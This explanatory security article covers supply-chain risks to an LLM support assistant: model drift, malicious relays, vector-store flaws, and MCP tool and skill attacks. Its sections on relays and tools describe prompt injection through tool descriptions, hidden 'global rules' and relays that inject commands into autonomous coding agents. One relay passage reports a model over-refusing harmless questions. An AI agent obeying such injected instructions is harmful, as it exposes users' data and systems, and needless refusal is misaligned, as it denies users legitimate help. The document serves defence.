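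The test could detect a change even when the prompts were unrelated to it. After Gao and colleagues gave a model extra training on computer code, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. A customer therefore doesn't need to guess which behaviour a provider will alter.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested nine companies that offered Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each service with the original, for less than a dollar per audit. Of 31 endpoints (each being one model served by one provider), 11 gave different output from Meta's weights. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, one or two would be expected by chance. Some endpoints were further from the original than a completely different model would have been.

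The billing company can't make the same comparison for a closed model, because only the provider has the weights. It can compare the model's current answers with earlier ones and may detect a change, but it can't tell from this whether the earlier version was the right one.

### Cheaper checks that can run every hour

Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability method makes frequent monitoring much cheaper. Along with the text, some services return the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities, which reveal changes that don't show in the text. For example, if the probability of one word falls from 99% to 90%, a customer who reads a few answers will probably still see that word each time.

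The researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" once an hour and asked for one token in reply. They averaged each candidate token's log probability over 24 samples, did the same for the next 24, and took the average difference between the two sets. In laboratory tests on open models, this method could detect one additional training step.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Customers might expect those models to be especially stable, since anyone can keep a copy of the original weights.

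Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text, because the probabilities stayed the same.

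Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large relay, returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues later developed a test that needs only text. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, so a small change in the model doesn't show in the output. The test therefore uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that a model that used to alternate between the two tokens returns only one of them.

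The researchers found border inputs for about three quarters of 131 endpoints just by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those whose replies differed. For monitoring, they recorded 50 replies to each of five border inputs, then compared three new replies to each with that record every day.

One study found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. On January 29, 2026, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving answers from the new one.

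| Method | What the customer needs | Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | How the researchers limited false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a sample from a trusted version or an earlier date | $146 | A 5% threshold for each test |
| Log-probability tracking | A service that returns log probabilities | $0.14 | A shift at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average |
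| Border inputs | Text with the first token visible, and prompts found separately for each endpoint | $2.20 | A change that lasted at least four days |

Strict thresholds reduce false alarms but also hide small or short-lived changes. A fault that lasts two days would not count as a change under the four-day rule. Border inputs have another weakness. Many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, so if the assistant runs at 0.7, a test at zero may miss a fault that affects its customers.

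A monitoring alarm shows that the output has shifted, but not why. Leshin and colleagues built a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and accumulates evidence across repeated checks. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model may have been the same. An alarm is therefore a reason for the company to repeat its own tests of the assistant's refusals, but can't replace those tests.

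All these methods also assume that the provider treats test requests like any other requests. A provider that recognized a test request, such as an "x" sent every hour, could answer it from an unchanged copy of the model.

### Movement inside a dated snapshot

OpenAI has included a field called `system_fingerprint` with each response to help customers detect changes. It is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the response. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots. They used one account and one prompt, set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, which determines the random draws.

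The fingerprints changed often. The steadiest snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37 different ones, and `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` returned 163. No name's most common fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of its responses. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 fingerprints with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated model name doesn't lead to a consistent configuration. That seems right, but the fingerprints don't show that the answers changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint field covers, and a server update could change the fingerprint without affecting the answers.

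The log-probability study suggests that many of these changes have little effect. It tracked `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` from June to December 2025 and found no change large enough to raise an alarm. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints for the same snapshot. Both results can be correct, because the periods don't overlap and small shifts didn't trigger the alarm. The backend serving a snapshot probably changes all the time, while the model's behaviour usually stays about the same.

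Because this signal changes all day, customers have no usable warning from the provider about when to repeat their tests. OpenAI has also deprecated the field, and its newer interface does not return it.

### What a relay can do

People use relays because they offer lower prices, easier payment, one key for many providers, or models that are unavailable in their country. To use one, a programmer only has to change the address the software sends its requests to. Encryption protects the traffic on the way to the relay and again on the way to the provider, but the relay decrypts everything in between.

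If the support assistant used a relay, the relay's operator could read the bakery's question and every document in the prompt. The operator could send the question to a cheaper model and label the answer with the expensive one's name. It could also change the address in the model's request to email the June bill. The assistant would receive a correctly formatted request and have no original to compare it with. A gateway that the company runs itself can read and change the same traffic, which is one reason an attacker would want to take it over.

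Customers may not know who handles their traffic. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a chain in which a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao buys access from a larger reseller, which goes through OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. Each of them can read and change all the traffic, but the customer chose only the Taobao reseller.

### Malicious relays in April 2026, none confirmed in November

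Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free relays. They ran a coding agent, a program that lets a model execute commands on a computer, through each relay. The agent worked in an isolated environment and executed every command the relay returned. The researchers also exposed bait credentials to the relays.

One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the commands. Seventeen free relays led to someone using a planted login for Amazon's cloud, and one led to the theft of a small amount of cryptocurrency. Two of the malicious relays hid what they were doing. According to Crosley's account of the full paper, one worked normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking for approval and were working on Rust or Go projects.

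An honest operator can expose its customers too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other relay operators began sending their customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens, and the traffic exposed 99 credentials from strangers' coding sessions. In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could have taken control with one altered reply.

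In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues examined 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers asked each model 25 questions five times, through the relay and through the official service, and compared the shares of correct answers.

The comparison flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the others. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. A flagged relay may not have swapped the model, since added instructions or different settings could also lower the score. The test can also miss swaps. In a simulation where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests for Astra, it detected the substitution only 4% of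 the time.

Some results changed when Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Of 35 combinations of relay and model, nine were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Three of the five lost flags had been for small differences that may have been noise. Other changes were less likely to be noise. One relay that had matched the official Astra in the first round got many more answers wrong in the second, including denials that well-known recent events had happened. This would fit a relay that had started sending some traffic to an older model.

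Another relay's Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions in the second round, while the official service refused one. This relay changed refusal, a security-critical behaviour, although towards too much caution.

Wu and colleagues also looked for malicious additions in 3,332 responses to ordinary requests about code and software installation, and confirmed none. But in the first round, four relays returned tool calls (requests by the model to perform an action) even though the researchers had switched them off. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls. The official services returned none, and the relays returned none in the second round. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and the researchers did not execute them. The relays may not have intended the calls, since a fault in converting between providers' formats could also produce them. Either way, an application that performs any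 action it receives would be at risk.

Five relays reported thousands more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36, while two relays reported 4,416. The relays may have inflated the count or put long hidden instructions ahead of the customer's. Hidden instructions could weaken protection by conflicting with the company's own rules, such as the ban on emailing outsiders.

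The November study does not contradict the April one. Liu and colleagues took most of their relays from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and 400 of the 428 were free. Wu and colleagues chose paid services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal. Only one of the 28 paid relays in the April study was malicious. At that rate, even a perfect test would find no malicious relays in a sample of 20 nearly half the time.

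The tests also differed. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests, included no credentials and executed nothing, so they would have missed a relay that attacked only autonomous coding agents or one that copied passwords. Their result is good evidence that these 20 services did not routinely insert malicious code into ordinary answers, but it would not justify trusting any of them with an agent that can act without approval.

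### Attested relays and signed responses

Customers can screen what a relay sends back. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked commands unless they used approved download sites and packages. It stopped every simple attack in their tests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. However, an attacker who knew about the filter and placed malicious code on an approved site got past it every time. Screening is easier for the support assistant because its code can compare each email address with the customer's records, which works no matter who altered the request. Filtering replies cannot stop a relay from copying the prompt.

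*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a relay designed to take that ability away from the operator. AEGIS handles readable text only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. The enclave's hardware computes a hash of the program running inside and signs the hash, a process called attestation. A small program on the customer's computer sends the prompt only if the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the published code. The enclave then forwards the prompt unchanged to one of a few destinations written into its program. The operator still manages accounts and billing outside the enclave.

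In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked every type of attack that Liu and colleagues had described. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, while a model call takes about a second.

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is safe. Xie and colleagues kept the sensitive part to 851 lines so that people and AI tools could review it. When they planted ten errors in the code, Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight.

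The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. When a model streams its answer, an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from these alone. The enclave also doesn't protect the prompt from the service that receives it. One of the three services that Xie and colleagues connected was OpenRouter, which is itself a relay and reads the text.

Signing a response would protect it along the whole chain. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the requested action and its details, together with a one-time number from the customer. If a relay changed the email address, the signature would no longer match and the assistant could reject the request. As of April 2026, they knew of no major provider that offered this.

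A signature does not keep the prompt secret, because the relay reads the prompt before the provider signs anything. Unless the signature also covers the prompt, a relay could add its own instructions and pass on a genuine, signed answer to the altered prompt.

Neither defence deals with drift, since both take the provider's answer as correct. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a way to extend attestation to the model itself. The provider would run the model in an enclave and sign each answer together with a hash of the weights and settings. If either changed behind a snapshot, the hash would change too, and the billing company would know to repeat its tests. But only the provider can set this up, and doing so at commercial scale would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI services don't yet have.

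## Vector stores and downloaded model files

The company has no copy of the hosted model, but it can keep copies of the assistant's vector store and embedding model, the small downloaded model that turns text into numbers, and decide when to update them. It loses that control if its servers download the newest files every time they start, or if it rents the vector store as an online service.

### How the assistant finds a passage

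Programmers call the list of numbers for each text an embedding, or vector. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, uses vectors of 768 numbers. No single number means anything on its own. The store compares whole vectors, often by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For two vectors *a* and *b* with two numbers each, the formula is:

*similarity = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)*

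The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Comparing a question with millions of stored vectors one by one would be slow, so stores build an index. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one vector and keeps moving to neighbours that are closer to the question. It examines only a small part of the store, so it sometimes misses the closest passage.

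As Eric points out, similarity shows which passage fits the question best, not whether the user may read it. If the law firm has a memo about rising software bills, that memo may be closer to the bakery's question than anything the bakery owns, so the assistant filters every search by customer, using a label on each passage. The store may not require a filter. In the sample query that Chroma, an open-source vector store, gives new users, the filter is an optional line. If a programmer leaves it out, the search still runs, but it covers every passage in the collection.

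The security of the bakery's documents depends on three parts of the vector store's code: the login, the check that keeps customers' data separate, and the code that loads stored settings. The settings matter because a store can save the name of an embedding model with a set of passages and load that model itself, so anyone who can change the setting can choose what the server loads. Researchers found serious flaws in all three parts in 2025 and 2026.

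### Chroma's missing check between customers

Chroma groups passages into collections. Each collection belongs to a tenant, a separate area that an operator can assign to one customer, and has a name and a long identifier called a UUID.

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that Chroma checks the tenant when a program looks up a collection by name, but not when it looks one up by UUID. All the operations that read, add, change or delete passages use the UUID. According to a comment in the code, no further filter is necessary because the UUID is unique. The UUID is enough to find the right collection, but the filter also stopped one tenant from opening another's. Anyone with a valid login and the UUID of another tenant's collection, such as a law firm's contracts, could read or delete its contents.

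UUIDs are hard to guess, but they aren't good secrets because Chroma's API puts them in request URLs, which often end up in logs. The support assistant is less exposed than some other applications because its customers never contact the store directly. An attacker would have to get the assistant's code to pass on another customer's UUID. The flaw is more dangerous for a business that gives each customer a separate Chroma login and relies on Chroma to keep their data separate.

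The flaw affects Chroma's Python server from version 0.4.17. HiddenLayer's second advisory of the same title also reports it in the newer Rust server, from version 1.0.0, and in the database code that Chroma Cloud uses. The evidence for Chroma Cloud is a query in the source code that does not filter by tenant, but another layer of the hosted service could still check who owns a collection.

Chroma's other permission checks don't reliably separate tenants. Its built-in role system checks whether a user may perform an action but not in which tenant, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026). The older V1 API, which operators can't switch off, gives the permission check no tenant to test, as HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) explains. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* adds that an attacker needs a login to exploit the V1 flaw and can't use it to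 run code. Red Hat's AI products include Chroma but don't run the affected server by default.

HiddenLayer first contacted Chroma on February 17, 2026, and had received no response by the time it published. On October 28, OSV's entry for the original flaw, *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), still gave 1.5.9 as the last affected version and listed no fixed version. A company that needed strict separation between customers could run a separate Chroma server, with its own login, for each one.

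### A login check that came too late

A second Chroma flaw let people without a login take over the server. When a program creates a collection, it can name an embedding model on Hugging Face and supply options for loading it. One option, `trust_remote_code`, allows Python files from the model's repository to run. Some models need this because the standard library has no code for their design.

*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) shows that the Python server loaded the model before checking the login. An attacker could publish a malicious model and send a request that named it. The server downloaded the model, ran the attacker's code and then rejected the request with an error, so from outside the attack looked like a failed request. By then the attacker could read the server's keys and every document on its disk, so filters separating customers' data would not have protected it.

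The flaw first appeared in version 1.0.0 and was still present in 1.5.8 in May 2026. SecurityWeek reports that it affects roughly 73% of the Chroma servers reachable from the internet. The real share is probably lower because Tonglet's figure counts servers running version 1.0.0 or later, and some of those will be Rust servers, which don't have it. Chroma's official container images have used the Rust server since 1.0.0.

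Tonglet recommends switching to the Rust server or, for those who stay on the Python one, letting only trusted machines connect. Switching removes one flaw, but the Rust server also lacks the check between tenants. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes how a logged-in user with permission to change a collection can point its settings to a malicious model. Moving the login check to the right place would not stop this attack, so the server has to refuse the dangerous option from everyone.

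### Flaws in other stores

Milvus, another open-source store, had two separate ways around its login. The first gave anyone who could reach the store full administrative access, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025). Wiz's *CVE-2025-64513* explains that the part of Milvus that receives requests wrongly trusted a header (a labelled field in a request) called `sourceID`, which an attacker could write. Milvus fixed this in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could remove the header from incoming requests.

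A company that upgraded Milvus to 2.6.5 still had the second flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-26190 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a second network port, for monitoring and management, that offered all of Milvus's functions without a login. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed the flaw. A test of the main login after the upgrade to 2.6.5 would have passed despite this flaw.

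Three other widely used stores had flaws that an attacker could exploit only with some existing access. The table draws on NVD's *CVE-2026-25628 Detail* for Qdrant, Andreou's *Weaviate security release* (2025) for Weaviate, and NVD's *CVE-2026-3172 Detail* for pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database.

| Store | What an attacker could do | Access needed | Affected versions | Remedy |
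|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | Add text to any file the server can write to, through a logging setting | Read-only | 1.9.3 up to, but not including, 1.16.0 | Upgrade to 1.16.0 |
| Weaviate | Create or overwrite files outside the backup folder when the store restores a backup | Permission to create objects | Up to 1.30.19, 1.31.18, 1.32.15 and 1.33.3 in four release lines | Install the November 2025 patches or switch off the backup modules |
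| pgvector | Read data from other tables, or crash the database | A database login | 0.6.0 to 0.8.1 | Upgrade to 0.8.2 |

The pgvector flaw was in the code that builds an index. The Build's *pgvector 0.8.2 and the trouble with parallel HNSW* explains that several processes each build part of the network of neighbours in shared memory, and that joining these parts is harder than merging an ordinary index. The leak happens during index building, so filtering searches does not prevent it. A company that kept its passages and its customers' account details in one database could have exposed those details through the search feature.

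Attackers can also reach a hosted vector store through its vendor. In late November 2026, intruders entered Qdrant's cloud service with stolen credentials that Qdrant used for internal automation. Antipov (2026) reports in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* that they gained administrative rights over part of the service, then took credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. Qdrant noticed the intrusion on December 3. It had not confirmed that anyone copied data from those databases, but it could not rule out the theft of customers' names and email addresses because it did not log who read them.

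Qdrant told customers to replace their access keys and look for unexpected changes to their data. On December 6, Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced urgent work in one Azure region that would take each database there offline for about 30 minutes. Pinning a version of Qdrant's software would not have kept the intruders out.

### Upgrades that change the search results

An upgrade with no security flaw can still change which passages reach the LLM. Replacing the embedding model is the clearest case, because each embedding model maps text to vectors differently. Vectors from two models are usually not comparable, even if both are good.

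Suppose the old model represents each text with two numbers, the first high for text about billing and the second high for text about logging in. The bakery's question about the June bill gets the vector (0.96, 0.28). The store holds two of the bakery's passages, an explanation of the June bill at (0.8, 0.6) and a password guide at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the question and the explanation, it is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6, or about 0.94. For the question and the password guide, it is 0.28.

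The company then installs a new model that is just as good but puts the two numbers in the opposite order. The question's vector becomes (0.28, 0.96), while the stored passages keep their old vectors. The explanation now scores 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.80, and the password guide scores 0.96.

| Question | Stored passages | June bill explanation | Password guide | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
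| Old model | Old model | 0.94 | 0.28 | June bill explanation |
| New model | Old model | 0.80 | 0.96 | Password guide |
| New model | New model | 0.94 | 0.28 | June bill explanation |

Real models differ in more complicated ways than a swapped order, so scores between old and new vectors can be close to arbitrary. The store normally reports an error if the new vectors have a different number of entries. If the number is the same, the search runs as usual and, as the example shows, can give the wrong passage a high score.

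The remedy is to recompute every stored vector with the new model and start using that model for questions at the same time. If only new documents used the new model, the store would contain vectors from both models, and some passages would become hard to find. A company may also change models by accident. Chroma computes embeddings with the Sentence Transformers library unless the developer chooses something else, so a developer who never chose depends on the installed version's default.

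In this example the customer filter still works, and the bakery gets a poor answer made from its own documents. A failed search can also weaken protection if the company keeps rules in the store. For example, one passage might tell the assistant never to send bills to a newly changed email address without a phone call. If the search stops finding that passage, the rule doesn't reach the model.

A changed distance measure can have a similar effect. Some stores rank by the dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths, so longer vectors score higher. Take a question at (1, 0), a relevant passage at (0.96, 0.28) and a less relevant one at (1.5, 2), whose length is 2.5. By cosine similarity the passages score 0.96 and 0.6. By dot product they score 0.96 and 1.5, so the less relevant passage ranks first. If every vector has length 1, the two measures give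 the same order, so a programmer may not notice the change until a later embedding model produces vectors of varying length.

An upgrade can also break cut-offs. Some stores return a similarity, where higher is better, and others a distance, where lower is better. If the assistant discards any passage with a distance above 0.4 and an upgrade makes the store return similarities instead, the same code will discard the best matches and keep the worst.

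Upgrades that change filter rules are the most dangerous of these because they can directly expose one customer's documents to another. Suppose the company loaded some of the law firm's contracts before it began labelling passages by customer. The old version of the store leaves unlabelled passages out of filtered searches, so nobody notices the missing labels. The new version treats a missing label as a match, and the contracts start to appear in the bakery's results. A post-upgrade test of customer separation would catch this only if the test data included an unlabelled passage.

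The order of filtering and ranking also matters. A store might select the ten closest passages from all customers and only then remove those that don't belong to the bakery. If all ten belong to the law firm, the bakery gets nothing, even though it has relevant documents. Eric advises excluding forbidden passages before ranking, and warns that leaving the application to remove them afterwards can break the separation between customers. Any fault in that removal would put the law firm's text in the bakery's prompt.

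### What a downloaded model contains

Loading a model file can run code. Many older model files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and one kind of instruction calls a function named in the file. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands, which will then run as soon as the server loads the file.

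By default, PyTorch, a library that many model developers use, now calls only functions on an approved list when it loads such a file. Programmers can turn this restriction off, and may be tempted to when an old file won't load.

A safetensors file contains a short table with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no instructions to run, so loading it should only copy the numbers into memory. This protects the server from malicious code in the weights file, but the weights themselves may still be untrustworthy. For example, an attacker could train an embedding model to place the attacker's documents close to common questions, then publish it in safetensors.

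A safe weights file also doesn't protect against malicious code in the repository's other files. The attack on Chroma used Python files that came with the model, so it would have worked with any weights format. A company that uses a model with custom code has to treat the model's repository like any other software package.

Changes to a tokenizer or chat template can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so a hash of the weights would not detect them. A tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens and converts the model's output back into text. Suppose the company also runs a small downloaded model that reads each incoming message and answers "allow" or "block", each a single token. If someone swaps the numbers of those two words in the tokenizer's vocabulary file, the model still outputs the number it learned for "block", but the tokenizer now converts it to "allow". Most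 incoming messages contain neither word, so the model classifies them as before, but the assistant acts on the opposite answer.

A chat template can be a security risk if the company runs an open model on its own servers. The template is a short program that combines the company's instructions, the customer's messages and the model's earlier replies into one text, with markers to show which is which. A malicious template could add an instruction to send a copy elsewhere whenever a message mentions an invoice, and this instruction wouldn't appear in the company's own code. If the software that runs the template doesn't restrict what it can do, the template may also be able to run commands on the server.

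Well-intentioned corrections to a template can also affect the model's behavior. Some templates put the company's instructions in their own section, while others put them at the start of the customer's first message. Switching from one to the other may change how firmly the model follows the ban on emailing outsiders.

GGUF, a format people often use to run models on ordinary computers, can store the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file. A hash of the whole file then covers all three, but anyone who wants to know what the template does still has to extract and read it.

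### Why a repository name is not a version

A repository on a model hub such as Hugging Face is a version-controlled folder named by account and model, as in `bakery-tools/embedder`. A program that requests only the name normally gets the current files, which the publisher can replace at any time without changing the name.

Servers usually keep a local copy of the files they download, so a publisher's change can go unnoticed or reach only some servers. Suppose the assistant runs on two servers and the publisher uploads a new embedding model. One server later fails, and its replacement, which has no local copy, downloads the new model. The two servers now compute different vectors for the same question. The bakery's employee gets a good or bad answer depending on which server handles her request, and a programmer who tests the older server will find nothing wrong.

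An account name can also pass to a new owner. If a publisher deletes its account and the hub lets others register the name again, an attacker can take the name and upload a malicious model under the old path. Applications, tutorials and other companies' catalogues may still refer to that path. Servers that download the model get errors after the deletion, then succeed once the attacker uploads the replacement, so programmers may assume the publisher has fixed the problem.

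Moving a model to a new account can create the same opening. A hub may redirect requests from the old name to the new one, so applications that use the old name keep working and nobody updates them. If the old account later disappears and an attacker registers its name, a new repository at the old path can replace the redirect. The application then downloads the attacker's model instead of the genuine one, with no outage to warn anyone. If the company had requested a specific commit (a recorded state of the repository), the download would have failed because the attacker's repository would not contain that commit.

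## Plugins and tool servers: changes after approval

The support assistant's mail plugin can send a customer's bill to anyone with an email address. The company approved the plugin once, after reading what it does and testing it. The developer can change the plugin later, and in some designs the change reaches the assistant without anyone installing an update.

### How a model uses a plugin

A plugin offers the model one or more tools, which are functions the model can ask the runtime to run. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. The mail plugin might offer a tool named `send_email`, described as "Sends an email from the company's billing address", with inputs for the recipient, subject, text and attachment. The runtime puts this information into the prompt along with the bakery's question. The model normally doesn't see the tool's code, so it relies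 on the description to decide whether to use the tool and how to fill in the inputs. If it decides to use the tool, it writes a request, and the runtime runs the code.

A tool's code runs with the privileges of the application that called it. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that a tool usually doesn't have access to the user's question unless the model passes it as an input, but that it inherits the agent's other privileges, including file access. A mail plugin needs only a message and a recipient, yet it may be able to read the assistant's provider keys.

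Many plugins follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that one tool can work with many AI applications. An MCP server is a program that provides tools through this standard. It can run locally, on the company's own machine, or remotely, on the developer's. When the assistant connects, it requests the list of tools and receives their current names and descriptions.

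### The code and the description can change separately

The company can pin a local plugin and check its hash before installing it. It has no copy of a remote server to hash, just as it has none of a hosted model, and the server sends its tool descriptions over the network at each connection. The lock file may list the small package that makes the connection, but that package's hash stays the same whatever the server sends.

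Suppose the mail tool's description ends with "Use only for addresses in the customer's account", and the tool's developer drops that sentence while shortening all the descriptions to save tokens. The assistant's files don't change, but the model may now be more likely to email a bill to a private address that isn't in the account.

An attacker who controlled the server could add instructions to a tool's description. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes how these can include "global rules" that the model then applies to other tools. A calendar plugin could therefore change what the mail plugin sends. Reading the description may not reveal the added instructions, because attackers can hide text with invisible characters, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out.

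Security researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull". According to *MCP-38* (March 2026), the applications that connect to MCP servers did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

| What changes | Does a hash of the installed files change? | Does a hash of the description change? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a local plugin | Yes | No |
| Description inside a local plugin's files | Yes | Yes |
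| Description from a remote server | No | Yes |
| Code on a remote server | No | No |

*Same Name, Different Server*, a census published in September 2026, found that a public registry of MCP servers keeps no versions of tool definitions, so nobody can detect a changed description by comparing registry entries. The registry does keep versions of some other details. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host without any way to inform existing users. Many of these changes were probably ordinary maintenance, but a user would have had no easy way to tell.

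### The email server that copied every message

Companies use Postmark to send email. In September 2025, a developer using the name phanpak published the npm package `postmark-mcp`, a copy of Postmark's MCP server with the same name. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company had never published its server on npm.

The package's first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer. Neither the sender nor the recipient could see the extra address. Koi Security, whose monitoring software flagged the change, warned that the copies could include invoices and password resets. OSV published its record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26. The developer deleted the package from npm, but existing installations kept sending copies.

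Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over 15 versions. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, two days before the malicious version. If that is correct, the package had a clean record of only two days.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organizations used the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Paubox reports only 1,643 total downloads before its removal.

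The support assistant's check on email addresses would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because the model's request would have contained only the bakery's address. The plugin added the second address afterwards. A block on unknown network destinations would probably have missed it too, since the copy was sent through Postmark's genuine service. To catch it, the company would have had to check the recipients after the plugin had processed the message.

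Other attackers have imitated official tool servers. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded an npm package called `mcp-server-postgres`, which posed as the official server for a popular database and sent out details of the machine during installation.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is a set of instructions that an agent follows to do a particular kind of task. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, contains a name, a description and plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent uses the description to decide when the skill is relevant, then follows the instructions. A skill can therefore do harm without containing malicious code, for example through an instruction for the agent or its user to install a program from elsewhere.

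Attackers did this on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the AI assistant OpenClaw. Koi Security (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to February 1. The documentation for 335 of them listed a "prerequisite" that was malware. The Mac version stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. If Koi scanned them all, the malicious share fell from 12% to about 8%.

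Most of these skills were malicious from the start, so requiring approval for later changes would not have protected users. ClawHub began screening skills with its own scanner and VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that had not been blocked. One included 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process.

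Another of the five, `money-radar`, offered advice on banks and brokers, but downloaded its list of products from the publisher's website every time someone used it. The publisher earned commissions through the links and could change the recommendations at any time after installation without changing the skill's files or their hash. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

### What a skill brings with it

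Skills can depend on other skills, on packages and on outside services. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1.43 million public skills and found that 36.6% had at least one such dependency. Only 1.4% had a field that could declare dependencies, so the researchers built a program to find them in the skills' instructions and scripts. In a test on 500 skills, it found 98% of the dependencies that human reviewers identified, and 92% of its findings were correct.

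Skills are also hard to pin. Only 20% stated a version, and 59% shared a name with at least one other skill, usually with different contents. A company that wants to pin a particular skill has to record its source and a hash of its files.

A skill can bring in many packages indirectly. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 referred to three other skills and no packages, but those skills led to others, and together they brought in 1,754 packages.

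Jia and colleagues searched the skills for patterns that can indicate danger, such as commands that run downloaded code or send out passwords. Depending on the pattern, 60% to 78% of the affected skills had it only because of another skill they used, so someone who read only the skill they were installing would have missed it. These patterns do not prove malice. Known malicious skills were easier to spot, since just 26 of the 194 affected skills had the problem only through a dependency.

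Removing a malicious component from a marketplace does not remove references to it. In 2026 the researchers found a skill that still referred to `postmark-mcp`, and other skills in the same repository depended on that skill. They recommend that developers record the exact version and source of everything a skill uses, as in a lock file.

### Hooks that run without the model

A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as when a session starts or after an agent edits a file. Programmers use hooks for routine jobs like tidying code. The harness, the program that carries out the model's actions, runs the hook directly. The model doesn't choose the command and may receive no sign that it ran, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop a harmful hook from running.

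In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack in which someone publishes a harmless plugin and later adds a hook in an update. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loaded the new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval again.

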